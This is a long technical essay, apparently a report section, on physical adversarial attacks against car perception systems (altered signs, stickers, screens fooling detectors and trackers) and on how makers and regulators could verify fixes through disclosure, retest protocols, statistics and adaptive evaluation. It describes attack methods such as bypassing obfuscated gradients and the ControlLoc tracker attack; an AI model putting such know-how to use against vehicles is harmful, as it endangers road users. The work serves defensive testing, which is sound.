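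A perception weakness is rarely limited to specific model versions, because models trained in similar ways may share it, including future ones. A single catalogue entry covering all of them would stay open indefinitely. Separate entries for every version would quickly fill the catalogue. Each would also need to include the attack's success rate, whereas an ordinary entry only records whether a version is affected.

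CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports about software flaws, described the whole class at once. Its vulnerability note of March 2020 covers neural networks that classify inputs and learn by gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC places the flaw in the algorithm itself. In slightly simplified notation, an attacker can take an input *x* that the trained network *f* labels correctly as *y*, and find another input *x′* such that

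$$\|x' - x\| < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\hat{\theta}, x') = y' \neq y$$

Here θ̂ stands for the trained parameters, ε for a limit on the size of the change, and *y′* for a wrong label chosen by the attacker. CERT/CC lets ε be arbitrary. Read strictly, this is too strong, because randomised smoothing can rule out such errors for very small changes. The definition also fits road attacks poorly. CERT/CC gives the stickers that misled a Tesla as an example, but a sticker is a large change to a small part of the scene. A maker that tested only tiny changes across the whole image would miss it.

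The note has little practical use for a car owner. CERT/CC notified no vendors and listed none, because the note describes no specific product. It has no CVE number, and its severity score is 0 because CERT/CC left the fields used to calculate it blank. Sorting such notes by severity would put this one at the bottom, beside genuinely harmless flaws. Someone worried about road stickers would learn that a Tesla was once vulnerable to them, but not which versions were affected or whether Tesla had fixed any.

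CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended that developers use adversarial training, test against known attacks, and add safeguards around the model. It warned that filtering the input, or merely making the model's errors harder to calculate, would not stop an attacker who knew about the measure. A maker that announces an input filter as its fix should therefore expect questions about adaptive attacks. CERT/CC last revised the note in June 2020.

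Some attacks combine a conventional software flaw with a perception weakness. Zhou and colleagues used a malicious update to change OpenPilot's camera images from inside the software. A CVE entry could cover the flaw that let the attacker install the update, and the maker could fix that flaw. The network's estimate of the distance to the car ahead would still be wrong if an attacker showed the camera a similar pattern, for example on a screen mounted on that car. The closed CVE entry would be accurate, but a buyer could wrongly take it to mean that the perception weakness had been fixed too.

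Bug bounty programmes can also exclude these attacks or leave their status unclear. The emergency-light researchers learned that Tesla's programme excludes adversarial changes to the environment. Mobileye invites reports about its products, systems and services but does not mention stickers, projections or false sensor signals. A researcher might assume these are covered, but Mobileye had earlier declined to call McAfee's altered sign an attack.

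Makers have a reasonable argument for excluding such attacks from payment. A researcher can usually produce another sticker that works, so a maker could pay many times for one weakness. But an exclusion can mean that nobody at the company has to reproduce the attack or report back. A maker could refuse the reward and still record the report, retest after updates and tell the researcher the result. UN vehicle rules require makers to monitor weaknesses whether or not a bounty covers them.

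### Four tested cars and five names

Wang and colleagues tested commercial sign recognition in four car models on sale and informed all the makers. Under an agreement with the companies, they kept the cars' identities secret. They published a list of five models, including one they had not tested, to make it harder to match results to cars. Disclosure went fairly smoothly, but the secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to verify a fix in a particular model.

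An attack worked every time on at least one sign-recognition function in these cars. Suppose the maker has since released an update. An outsider who wants to check the update knows only that the affected car is one of five, so each has a one-in-five chance of being the right one. If the outsider tests a single model and the sticker fails, the update may have worked, but it is also possible that the attack never worked on that car or that the car was the decoy.

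Testing all five would cost more and still be inconclusive if the sticker failed on every car. The vulnerable one might have improved, or the outsider might have printed the sticker badly. To rule out a bad print, the outsider would need to check that the same sticker succeeds on the old software. That requires knowing which version to look for, and updates may already have replaced it on most cars.

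The agreement also makes it awkward for a maker to be open. Announcing a fix for this attack would reveal that the company's car had been in the study and had failed, while doing nothing would keep the company anonymous. The maker of the decoy is treated worst, because readers have to assume an 80% chance that the researchers tested its car, even though they never did.

Anonymity could avoid these effects if someone outside the agreement knew what had been tested. The researchers could give a regulator or an independent laboratory the names, software versions and printed stickers, and the laboratory could run the test before and after the update. The agreement could also set a date for ending anonymity, just as coordinated disclosure sets a date for publishing the weakness.

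### Secrecy or publication

The case for secrecy is in some ways stronger for cars than for ordinary software. A computer user can often install a fix on the day a flaw becomes public, but a driver may wait months for one or never get it. Tesla had no plan to fix the speed limit weakness in its older hardware, so publication left those cars exposed for the rest of their working lives. The materials for an attack can be as cheap as a strip of tape. Naming the tested cars can also be unfair, because an untested rival may be more vulnerable. Some companies might stop cooperating with researchers if it led to bad publicity.

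Much of what secrecy is supposed to protect is already public. Sato et al. and Cao et al. released code and data for their attacks, so attackers can study working methods on open-source systems. CERT/CC even points developers to free libraries of known attacks for testing. But the two teams' project pages don't name the companies that replied, so buyers cannot find out which companies investigated.

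Publication can also reach people the finder did not know to contact, such as another car maker with the same camera, or a fleet operator who could switch the feature off at night. It puts pressure on companies as well. The private reports of 2020 and 2021 received many replies, but no fix was publicly confirmed, so it is hard to argue that companies need only more time and discretion.

The two sides disagree less if they consider publishing the attack pattern separately from naming the car. A ready-to-print pattern that works on a car without a fix helps an attacker a great deal and is of no use to most readers. Publishing the model name, software version and success rate helps an attacker choose a target, which is a real risk, but he still has to design the attack, and outsiders can't check a fix without those details. It makes sense to withhold the model name for a fixed period while the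 maker works on a fix, and to give the pattern only to people who will run the retest. This approach is harder to apply to older cars that never receive the fix, because the pattern stays dangerous for as long as they are on the road.

### What a useful fix notice would state

A fix notice should begin with the affected versions, giving both the car maker's release number and the supplier's model version. It should also list the cars that will not receive the update. It should name the specific attack family, such as printed changes to speed limit signs or projected pedestrians, because a claim of "improved robustness" is too vague to test.

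The notice should describe the test conditions just as precisely. Sato and colleagues listed 12 lighting conditions between 14.7 and 1,210 lux, roughly from dusk to an overcast midday, and 45 camera positions, so another team can repeat their tests. The notice should also give the number of runs, since an attack that fails in all ten runs could still have a true success rate of about 25%.

An invented example shows how short such a notice could be. Release 14.2, for cars with front camera B, retrains the sign classifier to resist printed changes to speed limit signs. In daylight at 30 mph, the reported sticker caused a misreading in 46 of 50 approaches before the update and in 3 of 50 after it. A new sticker designed with knowledge of the update caused a misreading in 11 of 50. Recognition of unaltered signs did not change measurably over 2,000 approaches. The maker did not test at night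 or in rain, and cars with camera A keep the old model.

The notice contains no pattern that anyone could print, and a regulator could repeat every test in it. A maker's lawyers would probably want to remove the result of 11 out of 50, which means that an attacker who had studied the update could expect to succeed about 22% of the time. Without that result, readers would assume that the attack now succeeds 6% of the time.

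## Repeating the attack after the update

The most direct way to check a fix is to run the reported attack against the old software and then the new, and compare the success rates. The comparison is useful only if nothing but the update differs between the two tests. In the repeats of the painted-wall video, the car and its camera changed along with the software.

### A retest protocol

The tester should first make the attack work on the old software, ideally with the sticker, projector or screen that the researchers used. This step matters even when everyone believes the report, because without it a badly printed or badly mounted sticker would look like a successful fix. Rebuilding an attack from its published description is also risky, because the rebuilt attack may not perform like the original. Wang and colleagues rebuilt three sign attacks this way, with advice from the original researchers.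 Two came within three percentage points of the published success rates, but the third succeeded 84.5% of the time instead of 60.5%.

Old software can be hard to get because many cars install updates over the air and don't let the owner reverse them. Testers can avoid this problem by using two cars of the same model. They run the attack on both cars while they have the old version, update one, and then alternate between them. If the sticker still fools the old version but not the new one, faded ink and changing light cannot explain the difference. A difference between the two cameras is also unlikely to explain it, because the attack worked on both cars before the update.

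The sign, its position and the light should be the same in the tests before and after the update. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, a fake stop sign fooled the detector in 85.4% of frames in sunshine, 74.7% under cloud and 47.8% at night. Someone who tested the old version at noon and the new one after dark could therefore report a large improvement even if the update had no effect. A fake speed limit sign in the same experiments worked in about 97% or more of frames in all three conditions, so no standard correction for light would suit both signs.

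Each run must also start with no signs stored in the car's memory. If the car stored a sign on the first pass, it may display that sign on the second pass whatever the camera detects. When the same team tried its fake signs on two commercial cars, it drove each car away from the site after every run and made sure the memory had cleared. The attack succeeded in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario.

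After installing the update, the tester records the car maker's release number and the supplier's model version, then repeats the attack from the original position. If the attack fails, the tester varies the distance, angle, light and speed, because retraining may only have changed the conditions in which the attack works. Yuan and Zhang (2026) show in *AdvScene* how irregular these conditions can be. They fixed printed adversarial patches to seven objects, including three road signs, and photographed each from about 300 positions. From less than a metre away, the attack fooled an image classifier in 63% of head-on pictures but only 0.2% of those taken from more than 45 degrees to the side. Between one and three metres, the figures were 61% and 67%. A tester who varied the angle only at close range would have wrongly concluded that the attack does not work from the side.

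The protocol also needs runs with a clean sign and no attack, because a car whose sign recognition has stopped working would ignore every fake sign and so pass a test against appearing attacks. A plain sticker the same size as the adversarial patch is another useful control, and *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) includes grey, white and random-noise versions. If a grey square hides the sign as often as the adversarial patch does, the adversarial pattern adds nothing and the detector has a more general problem with partly covered signs.

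Yuan and Zhang subtract the error rate without an attack from the rate with one, and call the difference the attack gain. This isolates the effect of the adversarial patch, but it can make a bad update look good. Suppose a car misses the attacked sign in 40% of runs and the clean sign in 10%, for a gain of 30 percentage points. After an update, it misses each in 20% of runs. The gain has fallen to zero, but the car now misses the clean sign twice as often. A tester should report both rates as well as the difference.

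### Four commercial cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues carefully tested attacks on production cars in a study presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2025. Their method would suit a retest after an update, although they did not compare software versions themselves. They chose three hiding attacks from earlier research, RP2, SIB and FTE, which had all fooled models other than the one used to design them. They built each attack twice, once on the open detector YOLO v5 and once on another detector, Faster R-CNN, and tested the resulting stickers against the cars as transfer attacks.

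One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both. Testing six stickers against each of these five functions gave 30 combinations. The researchers tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons, with the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, too far away for the car to detect even a clean one. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display a stop sign before reaching it or a speed limit sign on passing it. The cars recognised the clean signs in all 15 control runs. They could not have relied on map data, because the signs were on the roof only for the test.

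| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Designed on YOLO v5 | Designed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 15 runs | 3 of 15 runs |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 15 runs | 0 of 15 runs |

Twenty-eight of the 30 combinations had no effect in any run. The other two worked every time. Both were against stop-sign recognition in the same car, the only one that read both kinds of sign. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

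Published success rates were poor predictors of how the attacks performed on these cars. FTE had the best record and had fooled a commercial car in its original paper, but it failed in all 30 runs here. RP2 had the worst record, but one version of it hid a stop sign in three out of three runs. A carmaker that receives a report about another company's car therefore learns little from the attack's published record. It also cannot test one function and assume the result holds for another, since the car that missed the stop signs read every attacked speed limit sign.

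The overall figure of 6.67% averages very different results, so it does not measure the risk to a typical car. Two of the six stickers worked every time against one function of one car, while none worked against the other four functions. An attacker who can try several stickers needs only the best one, and could improve it by redesigning it for the target.

### How sign memory changes the success rate

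Wang and colleagues suspected that sign memory was a major reason for the low success rate. In every run of the memory test, three of the four cars kept a detected sign in memory until they passed it, and the fourth never did.

With memory, a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could store the sign, and an appearing attack at only one. The chance of success usually changes along the approach. If it is *pᵢ* at moment *i*, out of *n* independent moments, the probabilities of success for the whole approach are:

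$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad P_{\text{appear}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

This is why, over ten moments, a hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in only 35% of approaches, while an appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each succeeds in 65%. The average success rate can mislead even more when the rate varies between moments. In an example by Wang and colleagues, an attack never works in one half of the approach and always works in the other. Its average success rate is 50%, but it always fails as a hiding attack and always succeeds as an appearing attack.

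Memory cannot raise the hiding attack's success rate or lower the appearing attack's. Suppose that without memory, the outcome depends only on one moment *k*, such as the last one before the car must brake. Either attack then succeeds with probability *pₖ*. With memory, the hiding attack must succeed at *k* and at every other moment, so its chance cannot be higher than *pₖ*. The appearing attack can succeed at *k* or at any other moment, so its chance cannot be lower than *pₖ*. This holds even if the moments are not independent.

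The exact percentages are valid only if the moments are independent, and neighbouring views of a sign are too alike for that. In the example with ten moments, the real rates would therefore lie between 35% and 90% for hiding and between 10% and 65% for appearing. Counting whole approaches on the road avoids the problem, because each run produces one outcome whether or not its moments are independent.

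The number of moments also depends on speed. If the car can detect a clean sign from distance *d*, travels at speed *v* and needs time *t* to store a sign, it has about *d*/(*vt*) moments. Researchers usually measure success per frame in several distance bands, so Wang and colleagues convert those rates into an estimate for the whole approach. For *k* bands of equal length, with a hiding success rate *f_j* in each, the estimate is:

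$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{j=1}^{k} f_j^{\,d/(kvt)}$$

The exponent is the number of moments in one band. SysAA, the corresponding measure for appearing attacks, replaces each *f_j* with the chance of failure in that band and subtracts the product from 1.

These measures considerably change the assessment of published attacks. With full knowledge of the detector, RP2 hid a stop sign in 56.8% of frames on average, but its estimated success rate over a whole approach was 6.6%. FTE's success rate fell from 47.5% per frame to 5.2% over the approach, largely because it worked in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. SIB's hiding attack succeeded about three times as often per frame as its appearing attack, but the appearing attack succeeded more often over the whole approach, at 87.6% compared with 45.1%.

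If the detection distance is 30 metres and the storage time is half a second, a car has between four and five moments at 30 mph and about 27 at 5 mph. If a hiding attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each moment and must work at all of them, it would succeed in 62% of approaches at 30 mph but only 6% at 5 mph. The slow rooftop runs may therefore have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The true gap is probably smaller, because successive views are more alike at low speed, but a retest at parking speed is still a lenient test of a fix for a hiding attack.

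Memory cannot explain all of the results on the four cars. The car without memory recognised its stop sign in every attacked run, and the two successful attacks were against a car with memory. The scoring may account for part of this. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before reaching it, which a car can do without long-term memory. Differences between the detectors could also matter, but only the makers can examine them.

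If a car remembers the signs it has detected, an update can stop hiding attacks much more easily than appearing attacks. If the updated detector reads the real sign 95% of the time at just one moment of the approach, a hiding attack can succeed in at most 5% of approaches. For an appearing attack, if an update cuts the success rate of a fake sign from 48% to 10% per moment, the car would still accept the sign in 65% of approaches over ten independent moments. The rate per moment would have to fall to about 0.5% to bring this below 5%.

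A change to tracking or memory can strengthen the defense against one kind of attack and weaken it against the other. A retest of such an update should therefore include both kinds, even if the original report described only one.

### How much a clean retest proves

Suppose the attack fails in every run on the new software. If its true success rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

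$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all without a successful attack | Highest true success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

Medicine has a shortcut for the same problem. After *n* operations without a complication, the true risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, according to Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, who give this rule for *n* above 30. Some statisticians use a stricter limit. Bland (2013), in *Detecting a single event*, sets it at the rate where the chance of seeing no events is 2.5% instead of 5%. By that limit, the true rate could be as high as 71% after three clean runs and nearly 12% after 30. A maker that quotes a limit should say which convention it used.

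By this measure, the results for each of the 28 ineffective combinations in the study of commercial cars are compatible with an attack that works more than half the time. Wang and colleagues argue that they could not calculate statistical significance for individual combinations because the three results for each did not vary. That is true of tests that divide by the standard deviation, but the formula above works even when all the results are the same.

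They also argue that a few more runs would probably not change the results, since each approach already gave the attack several moments to work. For hiding attacks on cars with memory, this argument is weaker than it seems. If an attack must beat the detector at all ten independent moments in an approach, and has a 90% chance at each, it still fails in three approaches out of three 28% of the time. The three clean runs are therefore some evidence about the car's behaviour, but they do not show that the detector resists the attack. The two combinations with three successes are stronger evidence. On the same assumptions, an attack would need about a 90% chance at each moment to have even a 5% chance of succeeding in three approaches in a row.

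A before-and-after comparison tests whether the update changed anything. Suppose the attack works in all three runs on the old version and in none of three on the new. If the update made no difference, the three successes could fall among the six runs in 20 equally likely ways, only one of which puts them all on the old version. The one-sided exact p-value is therefore 1/20, or 0.05, which only just meets the usual standard. With the same pattern over five runs on each version, it drops to 1/252, or 0.004, which is convincing evidence of a change. But five runs without a successful attack still allow a true success rate of up to 45% on the new software, so showing that the attack has become rare takes far more runs than showing that the update helped.

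The tester should fix the number of runs in advance. Anyone who keeps going until 59 clean runs come in a row will eventually get them, even if the attack still sometimes fools the car. If the plan allows for one successful attack, the tester needs 93 runs to support the same claim that the success rate is under 5%. An attack that still works in 3 runs out of 50 has an observed success rate of 6%, but its true rate could be nearly 15%.

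These limits apply only to the conditions in the test. If the attack fails in all of about 60 runs divided equally among six light levels, the 5% limit applies to the average success rate across all six. The ten failures at any one level are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% at that level. A sensible compromise is to try many conditions with a few runs each, then use most of the runs where the attack came closest to working.

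The same arithmetic applies to the controls. Three correct readings of a clean sign are compatible with a car that reads only 37% of clean signs correctly. This is one reason to run regression tests on recorded drives, which can contain thousands of signs.

Testing time is an obstacle, but a smaller one for a maker than for the researchers. Wang and colleagues needed more than two hours per car for three runs with each of 14 signs, or roughly three minutes a run. They decided against 30 runs per sign because those would have taken at least ten hours, and the light would have changed too much in that time. A maker that has to check one sticker on one car could finish 59 runs in about three hours. The 299 runs for a limit of 1% would take over 14 hours, so the maker would have to spread them across several days or do them in simulation.

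### Test track, simulation and recorded drives

Track testing is the only method that checks a physical sticker, the car's camera lens and sensor, and the car's braking together. However, it covers a limited range of conditions. The tester can make only a limited number of runs in the weather available that day, and safety may rule out the speeds and traffic in which an error would matter most.

A simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight, in any weather and at any speed. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated tests differ from real ones and described two ways in which simulators mislead. A simulator with unrealistic flaws creates false alarms, and engineers spend their time on errors that no real car would make. If the simulator is easier than reality, failures never show up, and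 the result is false confidence, which is the greater danger for a retest.

Perception is also the hardest part to simulate. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), testers from several companies said that a simulator good enough for planning or control may still be unsuitable for perception. Two said lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour were costly or difficult to reproduce. An adversarial patch depends on these details, since a slight change in colour can decide whether it works.

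Some methods combine a real vehicle with simulated images. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four set-ups using a small model car on indoor tracks: pure simulation, ordinary driving with real sensors, a real car that moved but received only simulated images, and mixed reality, in which virtual objects are added to the live camera and lidar data. Mixed reality came closest to real driving, and differences in perception affected the car's behaviour more than differences in how it moved. The size of these effects may not carry over to a full-size car on a road, but the ranking makes sense. It suggests that putting a real car on rollers in front of simulated images would add little to a retest of a sticker. Even mixed reality doesn't test how the lens captures a sticker, because the virtual sticker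 is added directly to the camera data.

Yuan and Zhang measured how much an attack's success rate changes when the adversarial patch is added digitally instead of printed. They compared photographs of the printed patch with two digital substitutes. One was a flat copy pasted into an image of the scene. The other was attached to the object's surface in a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene, built from photographs. Overall, the attack succeeded in 45.3% of views with the printed patch, 51.7% with the flat copy and 46.0% with the reconstruction.

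In close views from a steep angle, the flat copy predicted success in 60% of cases when the printed pattern worked in 0.2%, although its overall results were tolerable. The reconstruction was nearly perfect for those views but least accurate at longer distances. Beyond three metres, it predicted 42% success for head-on views when the true figure was 25%. Its overall figure was still excellent because its errors partly cancelled out. A driving test would need the longer distances, because a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to brake for a stop sign.

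In any simulator used to test the update, the sticker first has to fool the old software about as often as it does on the road. If it does not fool the old version in simulation, its failure to fool the new version there is no evidence that the update works.

Replay avoids artificial images by using camera output recorded during a real drive. The tester feeds the same recording to both software versions, so light, distance and angle match frame by frame, more closely than any track test can achieve. Replay is especially good for regression tests, because a maker can run years of ordinary recorded driving through the new software and list every sign it classifies differently from the old version.

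Replaying a recording cannot show how the car's path would change under the new software, though. If the new version would have braked earlier, the recorded car still continues at its old speed, so every later frame shows a view the updated car would not have had. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues cites several studies in which tests on fixed inputs and tests with a responding car identified different inputs as causing failures. An update that changes the camera's exposure also makes old recordings unrepresentative, since the new settings would have produced different images. Replay is also limited to attacks that someone has filmed. A maker that receives a report of an attack should therefore record many approaches to the real sticker, at several speeds and in different light, while the old software is still on the car. It can replay those drives against every later release and reserve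 track tests for conditions in which the attack still nearly works.

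## Testing a fix against an attacker who knows it

An update that withstands the reported sticker may still fail against a different one. Repeating the original attack gives testers little idea of how hard it would be to design a sticker that defeats the update.

Retraining can teach a model to resist only one kind of pattern. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, retrained a stop-sign detector on 416 images attacked with RP2, one of the sticker methods from the rooftop tests. They then tested it on images altered by FGSM, which shifts pixel values slightly in a single step. The detector's average precision on these images (a score out of 100 that falls with both missed and false detections) dropped from 72.7 before the retraining to 40.8 after it. A test on RP2 images alone could not have revealed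 this drop. The retrained detector still found about 60% of the real signs in the FGSM images, but a third of the stop signs it reported were false, up from a tenth.

A fix can also leave the model's errors in place and only make them harder to find. A white-box attacker finds them by calculating how the output responds to a slight change in each pixel. If the fix rounds 256 brightness levels to eight, most slight changes disappear in the rounding, so the calculation returns zero and the search stalls. Researchers call this effect obfuscated gradients. An attacker can often still find the patterns that fool the model by replacing the rounding with a smooth approximation during the search.

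### Running an adaptive evaluation

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one that begins only after the designers have completely specified the defence and is limited only by the threat model. The threat model defines what the attacker knows and may change. For example, it might allow an attacker with full access to the perception model to design one printed square of up to 20 cm and place it on a sign.

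It makes sense to test a fix both with and without full access to the system, and to publish both results. Attackers may rarely have such access to a car on sale, and most transfer attacks, which don't need it, failed on the four commercial cars. But outsiders can gain access, as Tencent Keen Security Lab did when it broke into a Tesla and fed its own images to the network. Full access also lets a tester find in hours what an outsider might need months to find.

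The tester then includes the fix in the attacker's objective. In general form, the attacker looks for the pattern δ, within the allowed set *S*, that achieves

$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[ L\big(f(g(t(x,\delta))),\,y\big) - \lambda\, c\big(t(x,\delta)\big) \Big]$$

Here *t* places the pattern in the scene *x* at varying distances, angles and light levels, *g* is any new input filter, and *f* is the updated detector. *L* measures how far the detector's output is from the truth *y*. The alarm score *c* comes from any new cross-check, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to avoiding the alarm. The search that produced the reported sticker used the old *f* and did not include *g* or *c*, so the sticker's failure against the new system shows little about how well the best pattern for that system would work.

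Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found that no single strategy would have defeated all the defences they studied, and they argue that nobody can automate the work of tailoring attacks to a defence. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts this with a tool that assembles attacks from reusable components. On ten of 24 defences, the tool found between 3.0% and 50.8% more images that fooled the model than AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, did. On the other 14, it did at least about as well. A maker could run such a tool on every release and reserve expert attention for large changes to the software.

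The tester should also increase the search effort until the success rate levels off. More effort should not produce a weaker attack. In the stop-sign tests by Chen and colleagues, random noise cut average precision to 70.5, while Auto-PGD, a many-step search that is usually far stronger, left it at 95.1. The two attacks may have changed the images by different amounts, and the detector only had to find one type of sign. Even so, when a search does worse than random noise, the tester should suspect a faulty search before concluding that the model is robust.

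Results should show the worst case. For *N* scenes and a set of attacks *A*, the worst-case success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\, \max_{a \in A}\, s_{a,i}$$

where *s* is 1 if attack *a* succeeds in scene *i* and 0 otherwise. Imagine three attacks that succeed in 20, 25 and 30 of 100 scenes. The best single attack has a 30% success rate, but if the three work in different scenes, an attacker who chooses the right one each time succeeds in 75%. A real attacker can choose this way, because he picks the sticker and the junction in advance.

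A tester who tries many attacks and reports only the best result is likely to overstate how well that attack works. If 20 stickers each have a true success rate of 5% and the tester tries each ten times, there is about an 83% chance that at least one will appear to work 20% of the time or more. The tester should run the apparent winner again and report only the new runs. If the maker changes the fix after seeing the results, the tester has to start again with an attack designed for the new version.

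### Defences that failed

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts more than a decade of defences that adaptive attacks later broke. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten methods for detecting attacked images. Seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, relied on obfuscated gradients, and adaptive attacks got around all seven. Tramèr and colleagues then defeated thirteen more defences. The designers of those thirteen had tried their own adaptive attacks, so a maker's claim to have run an adaptive test is weak evidence unless outsiders can see how hard it tried.

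This record doesn't give the odds for a car update. Researchers tend to choose defences they expect to break, and many of these cases involved classifying single images. For printed patterns on objects, the broadest comparison comes from Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences with 94 adversarial patches on 11 detectors, mostly on the task of finding pedestrians. Against hiding attacks, the detectors averaged 30.7 in average precision without any defence. Five of the defences performed as follows:

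| Defence | Mean average precision | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The top three defences are almost equal on average but differ by up to 15 points in the worst case. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for driving. NAPGuard was best at locating adversarial patches, but NutNet let fewer attacks succeed, so a manufacturer can't prove that a car is safer by showing that its defence locates patches accurately. In photographs of printed patches, the defences did worst when the viewing angle was within 30 degrees of head-on, which is roughly the angle at which a car approaches a sign or a pedestrian crossing ahead.

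The attackers in the table designed their patterns against the detectors alone. When Zheng and colleagues designed attacks against both the detectors and the defences, they could substantially bypass the defences. Defences with complex or random components held up relatively well, but this may be partly because working attacks were harder to find, as in the rounding example.

Success on pedestrians also did not carry over to traffic signs. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* tested three defences against its natural-looking fake signs. The attack succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard, 58% against SAC, which masks suspicious regions, and 44% against NutNet. With NutNet on, the system detected only 4% of ordinary signs, a far lower rate than for fake ones. NAPGuard preserved 97% of ordinary detections but stopped few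 attacks. Another defence, ContraNet, checks for a mismatch between an image's meaning and the features the model relies on. It caught only the fake signs without lettering.

In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concluded that no defence yet combined practical robustness, proof and the ability to work with large models. Adversarial training has survived adaptive tests best, but it lowers accuracy on clean images. *RedPhys*, published in June 2026, tested models that interpret physical scenes, including traffic, using 12 attacks and three defences. Larger models were not more robust, so replacing a network with a bigger one is not a fix by itself. Models with extra training in physical reasoning were not more robust either.

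### Distance to the car ahead

Chen and colleagues also tested fixes for Supercombo, the network OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They altered the part of the image showing that car and compared the result with the estimate from the clean image. A positive error in the table means the car ahead seems farther away than it is, and a negative error means it seems closer. All results are for Auto-PGD, the strongest attack on this task.

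| Fix | Error within 20 m | Error at 60–80 m | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +34.5 m | +8.5 m | none |
| Blurring | +25.6 m | +2.2 m | about 20 ms |
| Random resizing and noise | +5.0 m | −21.3 m | about 20 ms |
| Training on random noise | +7.4 m | +7.0 m | none |
| Training on four mixed attacks | +5.8 m | +1.5 m | none |
| Repair by a diffusion model | +5.0 m | −3.8 m | 1–2 s |

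A diffusion model generates images by gradually removing noise, and here it redraws the attacked picture. It did well on accuracy, but a car at 50 mph travels between 22 and 45 metres while the model repairs one image. Mixed training looks like the best practical choice, but it still leaves an error of almost 6 metres at close range, where that can determine whether a car stops in time.

These figures are probably optimistic. The test images came from the same sets of attacked images as the training data, and the team does not describe rebuilding any attack against the retrained models. Training on plain random noise gave nearly as much protection at close range as training on real attacks, which suggests that slight changes to the model were enough to disrupt the existing patterns. An adaptive attacker would search for new patterns that work on the retrained model.

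### Attacking the detector and tracker together

In the simulated drives by Wang, Luo and colleagues, tracking helped prevent the car from running an attacked stop sign. A maker could reasonably cite such results to argue that occasional missed detections do not matter. But *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) showed how an attacker can use the tracker itself to cause the error.

A tracker predicts where each object will appear in the next frame and matches the prediction to a nearby detection. Ma and colleagues put a screen on the back of a car and played an advertisement containing a few altered frames. The altered frames first shifted the car's detected position sideways, so the tracker calculated that the car was moving. They then hid the car from the detector for a moment while the predicted position drifted away. When the detector found the car again, it was too far from the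 prediction to match. Trackers take several frames to add a new object or drop an old one, so the software could keep using the wrong position after the detector had recovered. A car directly ahead could seem to leave the lane, or a parked car could seem to enter it.

ControlLoc needed an average of 2.8 frames, while an attack on the detector alone would have to succeed in at least 98% of 60 consecutive frames to have a comparable effect. On recorded drives, with four detectors and four trackers, ControlLoc separated the target from its track in 98.1% of cases. The team then filmed a real vehicle with the screen at four lateral positions, in three light conditions and against six backgrounds, making five videos of each combination. Baidu Apollo's detector and tracker lost the vehicle's true position in 79% of the videos. An earlier attack of the same type never succeeded in this test.

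To measure the effect on driving, the team fed the track movements from the videos into Apollo in a simulator. According to the paper's abstract, the attack caused collisions in 72.5% of runs and unnecessary emergency stops in 96.3%, while the detailed section gives 72.1% and 82.9%. Under either set of figures, the attack usually caused dangerous driving in the simulator, but a regulator would have to ask which set is right before using it as a baseline for a retest.

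ControlLoc requires full knowledge of the detector and some of the tracker's settings, and the researchers tested no commercial system. Their results therefore do not show that any car on sale is vulnerable. The results still undermine the argument that a tracker will make up for the detector's errors, because that argument depends on the attacker ignoring the tracker.

### Consistency checks and second sensors

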